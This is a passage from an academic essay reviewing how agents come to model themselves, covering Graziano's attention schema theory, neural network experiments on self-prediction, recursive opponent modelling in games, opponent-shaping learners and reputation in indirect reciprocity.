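Even then, the agent may need only a fixed pointer. A programmer could have it look up what others think of Player 3 and send all its requests from Player 3's account. Software with nested models of what players believe about one another can do the same. The agent would have a self-model in the broad sense, because it would use information about its own reputation to choose its moves, but it would not need to discover which player it was.

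The program can remain Player 3 for the whole game, but a fixed setting for the current round will be wrong as soon as the next round begins. Daniel Morgan argues in *Temporal indexicals are essential* that thoughts about "now" are clearly essential to explaining action, though he considers it an open question whether first-person thoughts are. In one of Perry's examples, a professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but leaves his office only when he realises that it starts now.

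Names can change too. If the server renumbers the players overnight, a program with a fixed pointer will start managing someone else's reputation. Other players may also avoid names. When Player 2 complains about "whoever failed to repay me on Tuesday", the program has to compare this description with its record of its own actions. A model told it is playing against copies of itself has a harder task, because a description of its character fits every copy equally well.

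In these cases, the agent needs a general ability to recognise that a name, description or remark applies to it, and to use that in choosing its own actions. This ability amounts to de se representation, even if the agent has no inner word for "I". Agents have many occasions to use it in social life, because people keep finding new ways to refer to one another. An agent that deals with the same few partners, under a name that never changes, could manage without it.

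## Neural networks trained to predict their own attention

A pointer fixed to Player 3 was enough for the program in the loan game, because the program could act only from Player 3's account. Similarly, a brain can directly control only its own attention. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain keeps a simplified model of its attention, which he calls an attention schema, and that people believe they are conscious because of what this model contains.

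Graziano uses "attention" to mean selective processing. When a hungry woman looks at an apple and a newspaper on a table, her brain strengthens the signals from the apple and weakens the others, so the apple has more influence on what she does next. To hold her attention there or move it elsewhere, her brain needs some information about where her attention is and where it is likely to go. In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, Graziano (2019) appeals to the engineering principle that a good controller contains a model of the thing it controls.

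Such models are crude. The brain's model of the arm leaves out the bones and tendons. It is also imprecise: if you put your hand under a table, your sense of where it is starts to drift within about half a minute. The attention schema likewise leaves out the neurons and describes only something inside the woman that has taken hold of the apple. According to Graziano, this is what she is describing when she says she is aware of the apple.

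Her statement "I am aware of the apple" draws on a model of the apple, a model of her attention and a model of herself. The attention schema supplies only the "aware of" part, and the "I" comes from the separate self-model. The theory therefore does not explain how a person recognises that a reflection or a description is of her.

People can attend to something without being aware of it, as one would expect if awareness is a rough model of attention. For example, a very faint image can attract people's attention even though they report seeing nothing. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, review experiments on how people use information with and without awareness of it. They find the best evidence for a link between awareness and control of attention, but warn that awareness may not be what improves the control.

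### Other people's attention or one's own?

The theory began in 2011, when Graziano and Sabine Kastner proposed that awareness is a product of the brain's machinery for social perception. *Social Neuro AI* (2021) summarises their idea as the brain using the same machinery to work out what other people are attending to and what we are attending to ourselves. This resembles Carruthers's view of self-knowledge, but applies to attention rather than beliefs and desires.

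Three years later, Graziano, in *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness*, put the steps in a different order. Nervous systems began to strengthen some signals over others about half a billion years ago. By about 350 million years ago, animals could direct their attention. He suggests that they evolved a model of attention to help them do this, and only later used it to understand one another. He thinks this social use mainly expanded at the origin of primates, about 65 million years ago, but admits that the date is hard to guess and that birds, cats and dogs may attribute awareness too.

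The two accounts are compatible if one system first controlled attention and later acquired social functions. But then the self-model did not originate in dealing with other minds, and the theory gives a social origin only for what was added later.

Graziano illustrates the social use of the schema with a man who walks into a room containing a doughnut and a puddle. An observer who knows that the man has noticed the doughnut but not the puddle can predict that he will get his foot wet. The observer is a machine with a hidden camera, so the man has no opinion of it. This makes its task like that of Humphrey's natural psychologist at the keyhole, and unlike the job candidate's.

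### An agent that learned to track its attention alone

The first experiments with artificial attention schemas involved only one agent. Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a neural network to follow a falling ball across a noisy screen and catch it with a paddle. The noise disappeared inside a small movable window, which stood for the network's attention. They gave the network a second display that always showed where the window was, and it needed this display to learn the task.

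Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* whether an agent could learn to make such a display for itself. Their display showed a black square that the agent could move freely. The agent earned up to 4 points for keeping the ball in the window and up to 2 for catching it.

| | Tracking the ball | Catching the ball |
|---|---|---|
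| Agent moves the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moves at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Agent trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep rough track of its attention. A separate network could locate the window 60% of the time from what the agent saw on the screen, and 81% of the time if it could also see the square. An exact copy of the window's position helped the agent no more than its rough record in the square did. The square helped most at moderate levels of noise, where the window was hard to make out.

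Piefke and colleagues made it easy for the agent to discover how to use the square. The square had the same size and starting position as the window, and both moved down one row at a time. Still, the agent learned to use the square without any other agent present. A simple self-model can therefore arise from the need to control attention, which counts against the ambitious claim that agents have no reason to model themselves until they deal with other minds.

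### Networks that judge one another's attention

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tested whether an attention schema helps agents work together. Teams of agents had to avoid wandering ghosts or clean a maze. The researchers compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to a second module with a memory. In the design closest to Graziano's theory, the second module learned to predict the result of the agent's attention and could switch off parts of that attention.

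This design did best, but Liu and colleagues call its advantage "marginal" and their results "preliminary". The agents shared their rewards, so an agent that controlled its own attention better would have raised the team's score even if it learned nothing about its partners.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) directly tested whether networks could judge one another's attention in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They adapted Liu and colleagues' design to a transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models. A transformer's attention is a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the input influences the processing of every other part.

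The experiment had four steps:

1. Farrell and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Half of the networks also had a schema and learned to predict their own attention.
2. They recorded the attention of some networks, the senders, as they sorted new pictures. They then made a shuffled copy of each record.
3. They retrained the last layers of other networks, the receivers, to tell real records from shuffled ones. Each receiver had originally learned to sort different pictures from its sender.
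4. They tested the receivers on records they had not seen before. Guessing would be right half the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points, while giving the receiver one raised it by 6. The receiver's schema helped much more when the sender had one too (10 points rather than 2). So a schema helped mainly by making a network easier for others to read.

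The schema didn't make networks better in general. Networks with and without it were about equally good at sorting pictures and at learning to sort a second set.

However, the schema both predicted the sender's attention and set many of the attention scores to zero. Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this change, so a regular pattern of zeros in the real records may have made shuffled ones easy for a receiver to spot. To test whether self-prediction mattered, one would need senders that switched off parts of their attention without learning to predict it.

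Another objection is that transformer attention works very differently from attention in the brain. Farrell and colleagues reply that both select the information that will have most influence on behaviour, so a model of either should help to predict what an agent will do. This is a reasonable defence of the general idea. But the receivers had an advantage that no person has, a record taken from inside the sender. People have to infer each other's attention from eyes, posture and actions.

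The team's last experiment is closer to social life in this respect. Two networks coloured in a picture together over many turns. Each could see what its partner had coloured before, but not what it was about to colour. They shared a reward that rose with the number of newly coloured pixels and fell when both chose the same ones:

R = 0.5 × (new pixels) / (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels).

| | Average reward | Average overlap (pixels) |
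|---|---|---|
| Both networks had a schema | 2.04 | 54.5 |
| One had a schema | 1.91 | 54.9 |
| Neither had a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 |

In the mixed teams, the network with a schema coloured few pixels, while its partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner had learned to predict the network with the schema, but not the other way round, which would fit the earlier result. But if one network colours very little, its partner can safely colour more without predicting anything. Two networks could also avoid each other by habitually colouring different parts of the picture. The rewards show that schemas helped these teams, but they are weaker evidence that the networks were predicting each other's attention.

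### Why self-prediction might make a network easier to read

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, suggest an explanation. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews, and also to predict the activity of some of their own units. Training reduced a combined error,

L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ_i (â_i − a_i)²,

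where L_c is the classification error, a_i is the actual activity of unit *i*, â_i is the network's prediction of it, *n* is the number of units, and the two weights set how much each task matters.

A network can reduce the second part of this error by improving its predictions or by making its activity easier to predict. Similarly, a forecaster who controlled the weather could make her forecasts more accurate by making the weather the same every day.

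The networks became simpler. Their final layers had more weights close to zero, and an estimate of how many parameters they effectively used also fell. In general, the more self-prediction counted in training, the larger the effect. Self-prediction did not make the digit networks more accurate, and it ruined the smallest ones when it was weighted too heavily in training.

Premakumar and colleagues propose that a network that can predict itself more easily is also easier for others to predict. Their experiment involved no other agents, so it did not test this. They removed the outputs that made the self-predictions before measuring complexity, and the networks were still simpler, which suggests that the benefit may not depend on having a self-model. If simplicity makes a network easier for others to predict, other methods of simplifying networks should work as well.

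An agent trained to predict its own states does not always use the predictions. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) gave an agent three self-monitoring modules, including one that predicted its internal states five steps ahead. The agent had to find food and avoid predators. Over 20 training runs, the modules did not significantly improve its performance, because their outputs became almost constant and the agent ignored them. When Xie made the agent's decisions depend on these outputs, the agent seemed to do better than before, but the improvement fell just short of significance (p = .06). It still did not significantly outperform an agent without the modules.

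In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) describe a schema that compresses a transformer's attention into a limited set of patterns and then reconstructs it. They report that networks with this schema learned faster and classified images more accurately, whereas Farrell and colleagues had found no such benefit. The compression could explain the difference by removing noise from the attention scores.

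*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) extends the idea from having a network predict its internal states to having it predict what would happen if part of its structure changed. This paper and the studies by Xie and by Saxena and colleagues all examine what a network can learn about itself, so none of them replicates the finding that schemas make networks easier for others to read.

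Some summaries overstate the social evidence. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues write in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that attention schemas have consistently improved performance on cooperative tasks. But two of the four studies they cite, by Wilterson and Graziano and by Piefke and colleagues, had only one agent. They also credit Premakumar and colleagues with demonstrating that self-modelling makes agents more predictable to others, but Premakumar and colleagues only conjectured this.

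### Being readable as a reason to have a self-model

If the conjecture is right, it reverses the argument about the job candidate, who models herself because the interviewer has a view of her. Farrell and colleagues' senders learned to model themselves first, without needing to represent the receivers, and this made it easier for others to form an accurate view of them.

Evolution could still favour such a self-model for social reasons. Premakumar and colleagues give the example of lions that hunt together, some chasing the prey and others cutting off its escape or lying in ambush. Each lion does better if the others can predict what it will do, so a self-model that made a lion more predictable could spread even if no lion thought about how the others saw it.

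This explanation works best where animals mostly cooperate. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that being easy to read is probably a disadvantage in competition, and a chimpanzee trying to reach a banana before its rival would do better to be unpredictable. Humphrey thought competition drove the growth of social intelligence, so the two explanations apply to different conditions.

Farrell and colleagues built the schema into their networks and trained it directly, so none of these experiments shows that social pressure produces a self-model. A better test would be to reward senders whenever receivers read them correctly, then check whether the senders had begun to predict their own attention. I suspect many would not, because a sender could become readable by attending to everything in the same simple way.

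### How people judge attention

People seem to know something about how attention normally moves. In a 2023 experiment by Kirsten Ziman and colleagues, which Farrell's team adapted for their networks, participants watched a spotlight move around a picture. The spotlight either followed a real person's recorded eye movements or visited the same places in random order. Participants could tell the difference more often than chance without any feedback, whereas the receivers had needed hundreds of labelled examples. Participants might have needed only a rule such as "eyes rarely leap back and forth", which is itself a simple model of attention.

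People's implicit model of attention can also be wrong. Arvid Guterstam and colleagues asked people to judge how far a paper tube could tilt before it fell over. Their answers were slightly different when a face was looking at the tube, as if the gaze were pushing gently on it. Few of them would have said they believed in such a force. Graziano would expect this kind of mistake from a model that represents attention as something flowing from a person to an object.

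The brain evidence mainly concerns the temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear. It is active when people think about what someone else believes, and damage to it can leave a patient unaware of everything on one side. In his 2014 paper, Graziano proposed that the same circuits attribute awareness to others and to oneself.

In *Monitoring Attention in Self and Others* (2025), Christian, Nastase and colleagues tested this by scanning 28 people. In one task, participants concentrated on their breathing and pressed a button when they noticed their minds had wandered. In another, they watched a video of an actor doing the same exercise and pressed the button when they thought his mind had wandered. For comparison, participants counted their own breaths or the actor's and pressed the button at every fifth breath.

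Just before the button presses, several brain areas, including the right temporoparietal junction, were more active during both kinds of monitoring than during counting. But judging the actor involved less activity overall, and activity in the right junction peaked lower down, though the difference in position may have been noise.

Some of the overlap could have come from making an uncertain decision, because knowing exactly when a mind has wandered, one's own or someone else's, is harder than counting breaths. An overlap would also fit either order, as with the scans of metacognition and mindreading.

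### Awareness, or only the claim to be aware?

The most common philosophical objection is that the theory explains why people say they are conscious, but not why they are conscious. Graziano largely accepts this description. In his 2019 paper, he argues that a brain can claim only what it has information about, so a theory of consciousness should explain where the information behind the claim comes from.

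Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, develop this reply by distinguishing two meanings of "consciousness". The first is the information that the brain selects and processes most deeply, which they think certainly exists. The second is a mysterious inner experience that seems to accompany this information. They argue that the second is the brain's simplified picture of the first, and that it is inaccurate but useful, like a map that shows a city as flat, coloured lines.

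Philosophers usually call such views illusionist, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classifies the theory this way. Graziano accepts the underlying idea but prefers to call consciousness a "caricature". People tend to think of an illusion as a mistake with nothing real behind it, whereas the schema normally works well and describes something real, which is attention. The word "illusion" also raises the question of who is experiencing it.

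The philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer have a more specific objection, which Thorat and Chopra endorse. A simplified model would explain why people's idea of awareness is incomplete, but not why awareness seems impossible to explain in physical terms. The brain's model of the arm is incomplete too, yet hardly anyone concludes that arms are made of something non-physical. Graziano can reply that people can look at an arm or an X-ray of it, but know their own attention mainly through the schema. That might explain why nothing corrects the impression that awareness can't be explained physically, but he still has to explain why the schema creates it.

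Artificial networks could at least help test the claim about reports. Normandale and colleagues propose looking inside an AI model for a variable that tracks its attention, then altering that variable. If this changed both the model's priorities and its reports about its own attention, the reports would depend on a self-model that also helped set those priorities. If only the reports changed, the model might just be imitating how people describe themselves in its training data.

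## Game-playing agents that model what opponents expect of them

*Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* (Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian whose decision to cross a road depends on whether he thinks an approaching driver has seen him. He only has to judge the driver's attention. A footballer taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who has studied her earlier kicks has a harder problem, because she has to predict what he expects her to do.

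Recursive opponent modelling means predicting another player by modelling that player's model of oneself, to some fixed depth. Programs that do this are useful for testing the social argument because their designers know exactly what each one represents. Li and colleagues had to ask whether their language-model negotiators kept a model of the partner at all, whereas for most of the programs below, one can check by inspecting the program.

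### Matching pennies

In one version of the game, player A hides a coin in its left or right hand and player B guesses which. If B guesses correctly, B wins a coin; otherwise A wins one. B has watched A choose left in seven of ten rounds.

If B expects the pattern to continue, it expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 coins on average by guessing left and to lose 0.4 by guessing right. So B guesses left. A can work this out, so it hides the coin in its right hand and wins.

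To do this, A has to use B's record of A, which may differ from A's own. Suppose A has also played ninety rounds against other people, and has chosen left in half of its hundred rounds. A's own record describes A more accurately, but A needs B's small, unrepresentative sample to predict B's guess. The 70% figure is also false of A's next move, since A is certain to choose right, and A wins because of this error.

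A also has to keep its model of B's record up to date. If A keeps choosing right, the share of lefts in that record drops to 64%, 58%, 54% and then 50%. A wins those four rounds, but then B no longer has a reason to guess left.

B may also be cleverer than this. Suppose B has mostly guessed left, and A considers two models of it equally likely. One B counts A's moves and guesses left. The other thinks, "A expects me to guess left, so it will choose right," and guesses right. Suppose too that either B makes the predicted guess 90% of the time. If B now guesses left, the probability that it is the counting type rises to

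0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The chance that it will guess left again is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and A can expect to gain 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 coins by choosing right.

But whatever B does, A can break even on average by choosing at random, which requires no model of anyone. In matching pennies, modelling the opponent's expectations helps only when the opponent is predictable enough to exploit.

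### Interactive POMDPs

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The agent gives each possible state a probability, revises the probabilities after each observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

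In an interactive POMDP, the agent also has probabilities for different models of the other agent. For agent *i* at level *l*, it consists of

⟨IS, A, T, Ω, O, R⟩.

Each interactive state in IS is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* is a state of the world and *m* is a model of the other agent, *j*, at level *l* − 1. A contains the actions the two agents can take, and T gives the probability that these actions lead to each new state of the world. Ω contains the observations *i* might make, O gives their probabilities, and R gives *i*'s payoffs.

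The model *m* includes *j*'s beliefs. If *j* is above level 0, these are about both the world and *i*, so *i*'s model of *j* contains a model of *i*. A level-0 agent, such as the B that counts A's moves, has beliefs only about the world and treats the other agent's behaviour as part of it.

After acting and making an observation *o*, agent *i* updates its beliefs as follows:

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(a_j | m) · T(s′ | s, a_i, a_j) · O(o | s′, a_i, a_j) · P(m′ | m, s′, a_i, a_j).

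The sum runs over the old states *s*, the old models *m* and the other agent's possible actions a_j. In words, *i* does four things:

1. It works out what each model says *j* would have done.
2. It works out how the world would then have changed.
3. It gives more weight to the possibilities that fit what it observed.
4. It works out what *j* would have observed, and revises *j*'s beliefs in the model accordingly.

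In matching pennies, A adds its latest move to B's record in the fourth step. According to *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), *i*'s update requires computing *j*'s update, which requires computing *i*'s, and so on down to level 0. Without a lowest level, the calculation would never end, and even with one it takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers *M* models at each of *l* levels, the number of ordinary POMDPs to solve grows roughly as *M*^*l*, so ten models at each of three levels means solving about a thousand.

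The picture of A inside this structure is a metaperception, like the student Jane's belief that her professor thinks she is incompetent. A attributes the picture to B and doesn't have to agree with it. A also doesn't have to discover that the picture is of A, because the designer has labelled the agents *i* and *j* in advance. These labels serve the same function as the fixed pointer that identified the loan-game program as Player 3.

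### How much each extra level is worth

A program that won an international rock–paper–scissors competition in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowed for the possibility that the opponent was doing the same to it. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents with up to four orders of theory of mind to find out how far this kind of reasoning helps. The table shows how these agents would reason in rock–paper–scissors if both players had mostly played paper.

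| Order | Reasoning | Move | Result against an opponent one order lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | She will play paper again. | Scissors | – |
| First | She expects paper from me, so she will play scissors. | Rock | Clear advantage |
| Second | She thinks I expect paper and will play scissors, so she will play rock. | Paper | Clear advantage, slightly smaller |
| Third | She thinks I expect scissors and will play rock, so she will play paper. | Scissors | Small advantage |

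A fourth-order agent usually beat a third-order one only if it also learned faster. The pattern was much the same in two versions of rock–paper–scissors with five moves and in Limited Bidding, a game in which each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses one per round, and the higher token wins. This suggests that the deeper agents didn't lack an advantage just because three moves left them no different predictions to make.

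Third-order reasoning seems to give little advantage because the second-order opponent becomes erratic. When the opponent's predictions stop working, it loses confidence in them and switches to simpler play. The third-order agent exploits this until the opponent recognises the pattern and returns to second-order reasoning, and the cycle repeats.

An agent's first-order beliefs were its estimates of how likely the opponent thought it was to play each move. After each round, the agent shifted these estimates towards the move it had just made. For example, if an agent with a learning speed of 0.6 thinks its opponent gives it a 10% chance of playing scissors, and it then plays scissors, the new estimate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 64%. Second-order beliefs are about the opponent's moves again, because they represent what she thinks the agent expects her to play. The second order therefore adds a model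 of the agent's expectations, but nothing more about its behaviour.

These models were usually inaccurate because each agent assumed that its opponent learned at the same speed as itself, which was true only by coincidence. The mistake did first-order agents little harm in ordinary rock–paper–scissors, though in Limited Bidding they did better when the speeds matched. Kenny and DePaulo found that people also base their guesses about others' views largely on themselves. These simulations suggest that such guesses can be useful even when they are rather poor.

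An agent can also do without representing its opponent's beliefs. In further experiments, de Weerd and colleagues found that rock–paper–scissors players seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from representing her beliefs. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not provide.

### Negotiation and changing conditions

The same group later had agents trade the coloured chips they needed to cross a board of coloured squares. Neither agent had information about the other's destination. Here a second-order agent had to account for what its offers revealed. One offer might let the partner rule out five possible destinations, and another only two, so the agent could choose whether to inform the partner or leave it uncertain.

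Zero-order agents often traded well, but each could get a larger share by being more stubborn, and if neither adjusted its offers, they reached no deal. A first-order agent prevented this breakdown, but its zero-order partner took most of the benefit. Second-order agents did better than their first-order partners, and two second-order agents divided the gains fairly evenly. But theory of mind did not directly increase the total gains. The best result for two second-order agents was below the best for two zero-order agents, partly because second-order agents made opening offers that they expected their partner to reject.

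Twenty-seven students then played against the agents. They outscored zero-order agents by 60 points on average, scored 50 points less than first-order agents, and did about as well as second-order agents. Their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced a second-order agent, although nobody had told them the agents reasoned differently.

A third set of simulations is relevant to the objection that habit can replace mindreading. Two agents competed to trade with a third. When the board and the agents' destinations stayed the same for a thousand games, an agent without theory of mind gained 14.8 points against a similar competitor, and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When everything changed from game to game, the agent without theory of mind gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22. Second- and third-order theory of mind brought further benefits, but fourth-order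 did not.

This result fits the idea that habits work only while conditions stay the same, but the comparison exaggerates the value of theory of mind. The zero-order agents kept a separate record for every board and hardly ever saw the same board twice, so they had almost nothing to learn from. In the two-player study, zero-order agents instead tracked how many chips each side gave up, which let them trade successfully on boards they had never seen. Similarly, a job candidate with good habits can cope with a new interviewer if she has learned the right things from earlier ones.

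In *HARBOR* (2025), agents with different personas bid against one another in auctions. An agent that could predict how its rivals perceived its beliefs and persona did not always earn more, and when all the agents inferred one another's beliefs, they bid more aggressively. Inferring rivals' personas helped an agent only moderately unless it also had a strategy for using that information.

### A learner that tracks what its teacher thinks it knows

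In matching pennies, A benefits when B misjudges it. A pupil normally wants to correct a teacher's mistakes about what he knows, since a teacher who overestimates him will move on too soon. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built an artificial learner that tries to correct such mistakes.

A human teacher showed the learner how to sort cards into two bins. The cards varied in colour, fill, number and shape, but only one of these mattered. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2, and green cards in either. After each card, the learner stated something it believed. The teacher stopped when she was sure the learner knew the rule.

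Teachers tend to make two mistakes in this task. If the rule is about colour, they keep sorting red and blue cards and forget to show that shape is irrelevant. They also expect the learner to talk about the rule they have in mind, and may misread statements about anything else.

The learner used an interactive POMDP to keep several models of the teacher, including some in which she made these mistakes. It gave more weight to the models that predicted her choices, and compared what it believed with what she seemed to think it believed. If the two differed enough, it added a second statement. For example, it might tell the teacher that she seemed to be teaching a rule about shape, but that it had not yet ruled out fill. Callaghan and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by using the interactive POMDP only to track beliefs, not to plan ahead.

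They recruited 35 people and analysed 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose software failed. Each person taught three learners, in varying order. One learner had the second-order model. The other two had no model of the teacher but, like the first, could make two statements at once, so that saying less would not put them at a disadvantage. The matched learner did so whenever the second-order model would have, and the other did so at random times.

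The main measure was how much each card taught the learner, compared with the best card available.

- **After two statements,** people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others (p < .003 for both comparisons). Callaghan and colleagues left out the random learner's earliest rounds, when informative cards were easier to find.
- **After one statement,** people chose more informative cards for both the second-order learner and the matched learner than for the random one.
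- **Number of cards:** people needed fewer cards to teach the second-order learner than the matched one (p < .044), but the overall difference among the three learners was only marginal (p < .082).
- **Stopping too early:** there was a marginal tendency to do this less often with the second-order learner.
- **Time and wasted cards:** the learners did not differ in how long people thought about each card, how long a session took, or how many cards people placed after the learner already knew the rule.
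- **Opinions:** people rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. They were no more confident in it and did not find it significantly more relevant, pleasant or easy to teach.

Many participants said that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught the second-order learner better without noticing, and that a harder task might show larger differences.

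The learner contains more information about itself than A does in matching pennies. It represents both what it knows and what the teacher thinks it knows, and uses the difference to decide what to say. To correct another's mistaken view of it, an agent has to make some comparison like this. But Callaghan and colleagues built the comparison in, and a simpler learner might have produced similar statements without estimating what the teacher believed. It could name its leading guess about the rule and add an alternative it had not ruled out. Comparing the original learner with a control that did this at the same moments would show how much the second-order model contributed.

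### Using oneself as a model of someone else

An agent that meets a stranger has no record of the stranger's behaviour to learn from. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* recommends that, in that case, a machine should use its own thinking to simulate the other agent. In 2018 Roberta Raileanu and colleagues trained agents that work this way.

Each agent had a network that chose actions from the situation, the agent's own goal and an estimate of the other agent's goal. In one game, two agents collected coloured coins. Each had a target colour that the other didn't know, and both benefited from coins of either target colour. To guess its partner's colour, an agent ran its own network from the partner's position and looked for the goal that made the partner's observed moves most likely:

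ẑ = argmax_z log f(a_other | s_other, z, z_self).

Here *f* is the agent's own network, a_other and s_other are the partner's action and situation, z is a possible goal for the partner, and z_self is the agent's goal.

Alvin Goldman thinks people predict one another this way. The agent doesn't need a description of its own habits, because it can run the network that produces them, but it does need to represent its goal. It uses that goal as its estimate of what the partner thinks it wants, which assumes that the partner already knows the goal. This is a crude metaperception, and it is wrong at the start of a game, when the partner is still guessing. The designers built in the assumption to make the calculation work.

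Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, instead gave an agent separate representations of its own state, its own beliefs about the world, the other agent's state, and the other agent's beliefs about the world, including where the first agent was. In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a grid of nine squares. When neither had theory of mind, both headed through the middle and got permanently stuck. When one had it, that agent expected the other to take the middle, so it went around.

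This task didn't require a metaperception. Both agents could always see where the other was, so the belief about the agent's location could be a copy of its actual location. The agents without theory of mind were also easy to beat, because they assumed the other was equally likely to make any legal move. An agent that had only learned that others take the shortest route would have avoided the collision too.

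### Changing how another player learns

All of these agents try to predict what another player will do. If the other player is learning, an agent can also try to influence what that player learns. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness".

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine how two players behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁ fastest, as if the other player were going to stay the same:

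Δθ₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

A LOLA learner assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of its own, η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), and considers its payoff after that step:

Δθ₁ = α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

To a first approximation, this adds a term to the ordinary rule:

Δθ₁ ≈ α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The new term measures how a change in the agent's behaviour would change what the other player learns, and whether that would help the agent. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that answers defection with defection makes defecting less rewarding, so the other player learns to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues used a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06.

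LOLA accounts for how the agent affects the other player, but not for what the other player thinks of the agent. The θ₁ in V₂ stands for the agent's actual behaviour. Even if B had seen only ten unusual rounds of A's play, LOLA would calculate B's next step as if B were responding to A's actual behaviour. When two LOLA learners play each other, each treats the other as an ordinary learner, so neither represents the other's model of it.

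In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues got similar effects without a model of how the opponent learns. Their method, model-free opponent shaping, treats each complete game as one move in a longer game. The opponent learns between games, and the agent learns by trial and error which way of playing brings the most reward over the whole series. Against an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned a form of extortion and earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation.

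This is strong evidence against the social argument's step from needing to influence others to representing their beliefs. The agent learned the value of its actions directly, averaging over the opponent's reactions, like the job candidate who has found that short answers lead to offers. In the simplest games, the designers gave it both players' current strategies as input, so it had some information about its own behaviour but none about how the opponent saw that behaviour.

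The method takes a lot of practice because the agent has to see opponents learn from the beginning many times. This is easy in a simulation, but a person can't reset a colleague's memory to find out what would have happened if she had been tougher with him in their first month. An agent that gets only one chance with each partner has more use for a model of how that partner will respond, or at least for habits that carry over from other partners.

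### Predicting oneself along with everyone else

In an interactive POMDP, agent A's model of the world includes agent B's expectations about A, but it doesn't predict A's own next move, which A is free to choose. Meulemans and colleagues' agents do predict their own moves. They are uncertain about their own future behaviour and learn about it from the same experience as everything else.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's agents model each other's reasoning only to a fixed level, so each must treat the other as a slightly simpler reasoner than itself. But Meulemans and colleagues prove that their idealised agents can form consistent predictions of one another with no lowest level, which the researchers call infinite-order theory of mind.

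Self-prediction allows two copies of such an agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Extra levels of opponent modelling would not achieve this, because defecting scores higher whatever the agent expects its copy to do.

Even so, cooperation between copies doesn't require this particular self-model. A much simpler program could compare the other player's code with its own and cooperate if they were identical. It would need to access its own code and treat that code as its own, but it wouldn't have to predict anything about itself or model what the other player expected of it.

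## Helping games in which a player's reputation decides who helps it

Strangers can rarely inspect each other's code, but they can often find out how they have each treated other people. If Anna lends a neighbour her ladder, the neighbour may never repay her, but someone who hears about the loan may be more willing to help her later. This is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. It gives Anna a reason to care about her reputation, and so perhaps to model herself.

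### One round of image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, turned this idea into a game in which players meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can help, which lowers its own payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount *b*. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a number *k*, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*.

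Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 10 to the recipient, and Anna, Ben and Carla all use *k* = 0. Anna and Carla have scores of 0. Ben has a score of −1 because he once refused to help someone.

1. Anna is the donor and Ben the recipient. His score is below 0, so she refuses. She saves a point, but her score falls to −1.
2. Carla is the donor and Anna the recipient. Anna's score is now below 0, so Carla refuses, and Anna misses out on 10 points.

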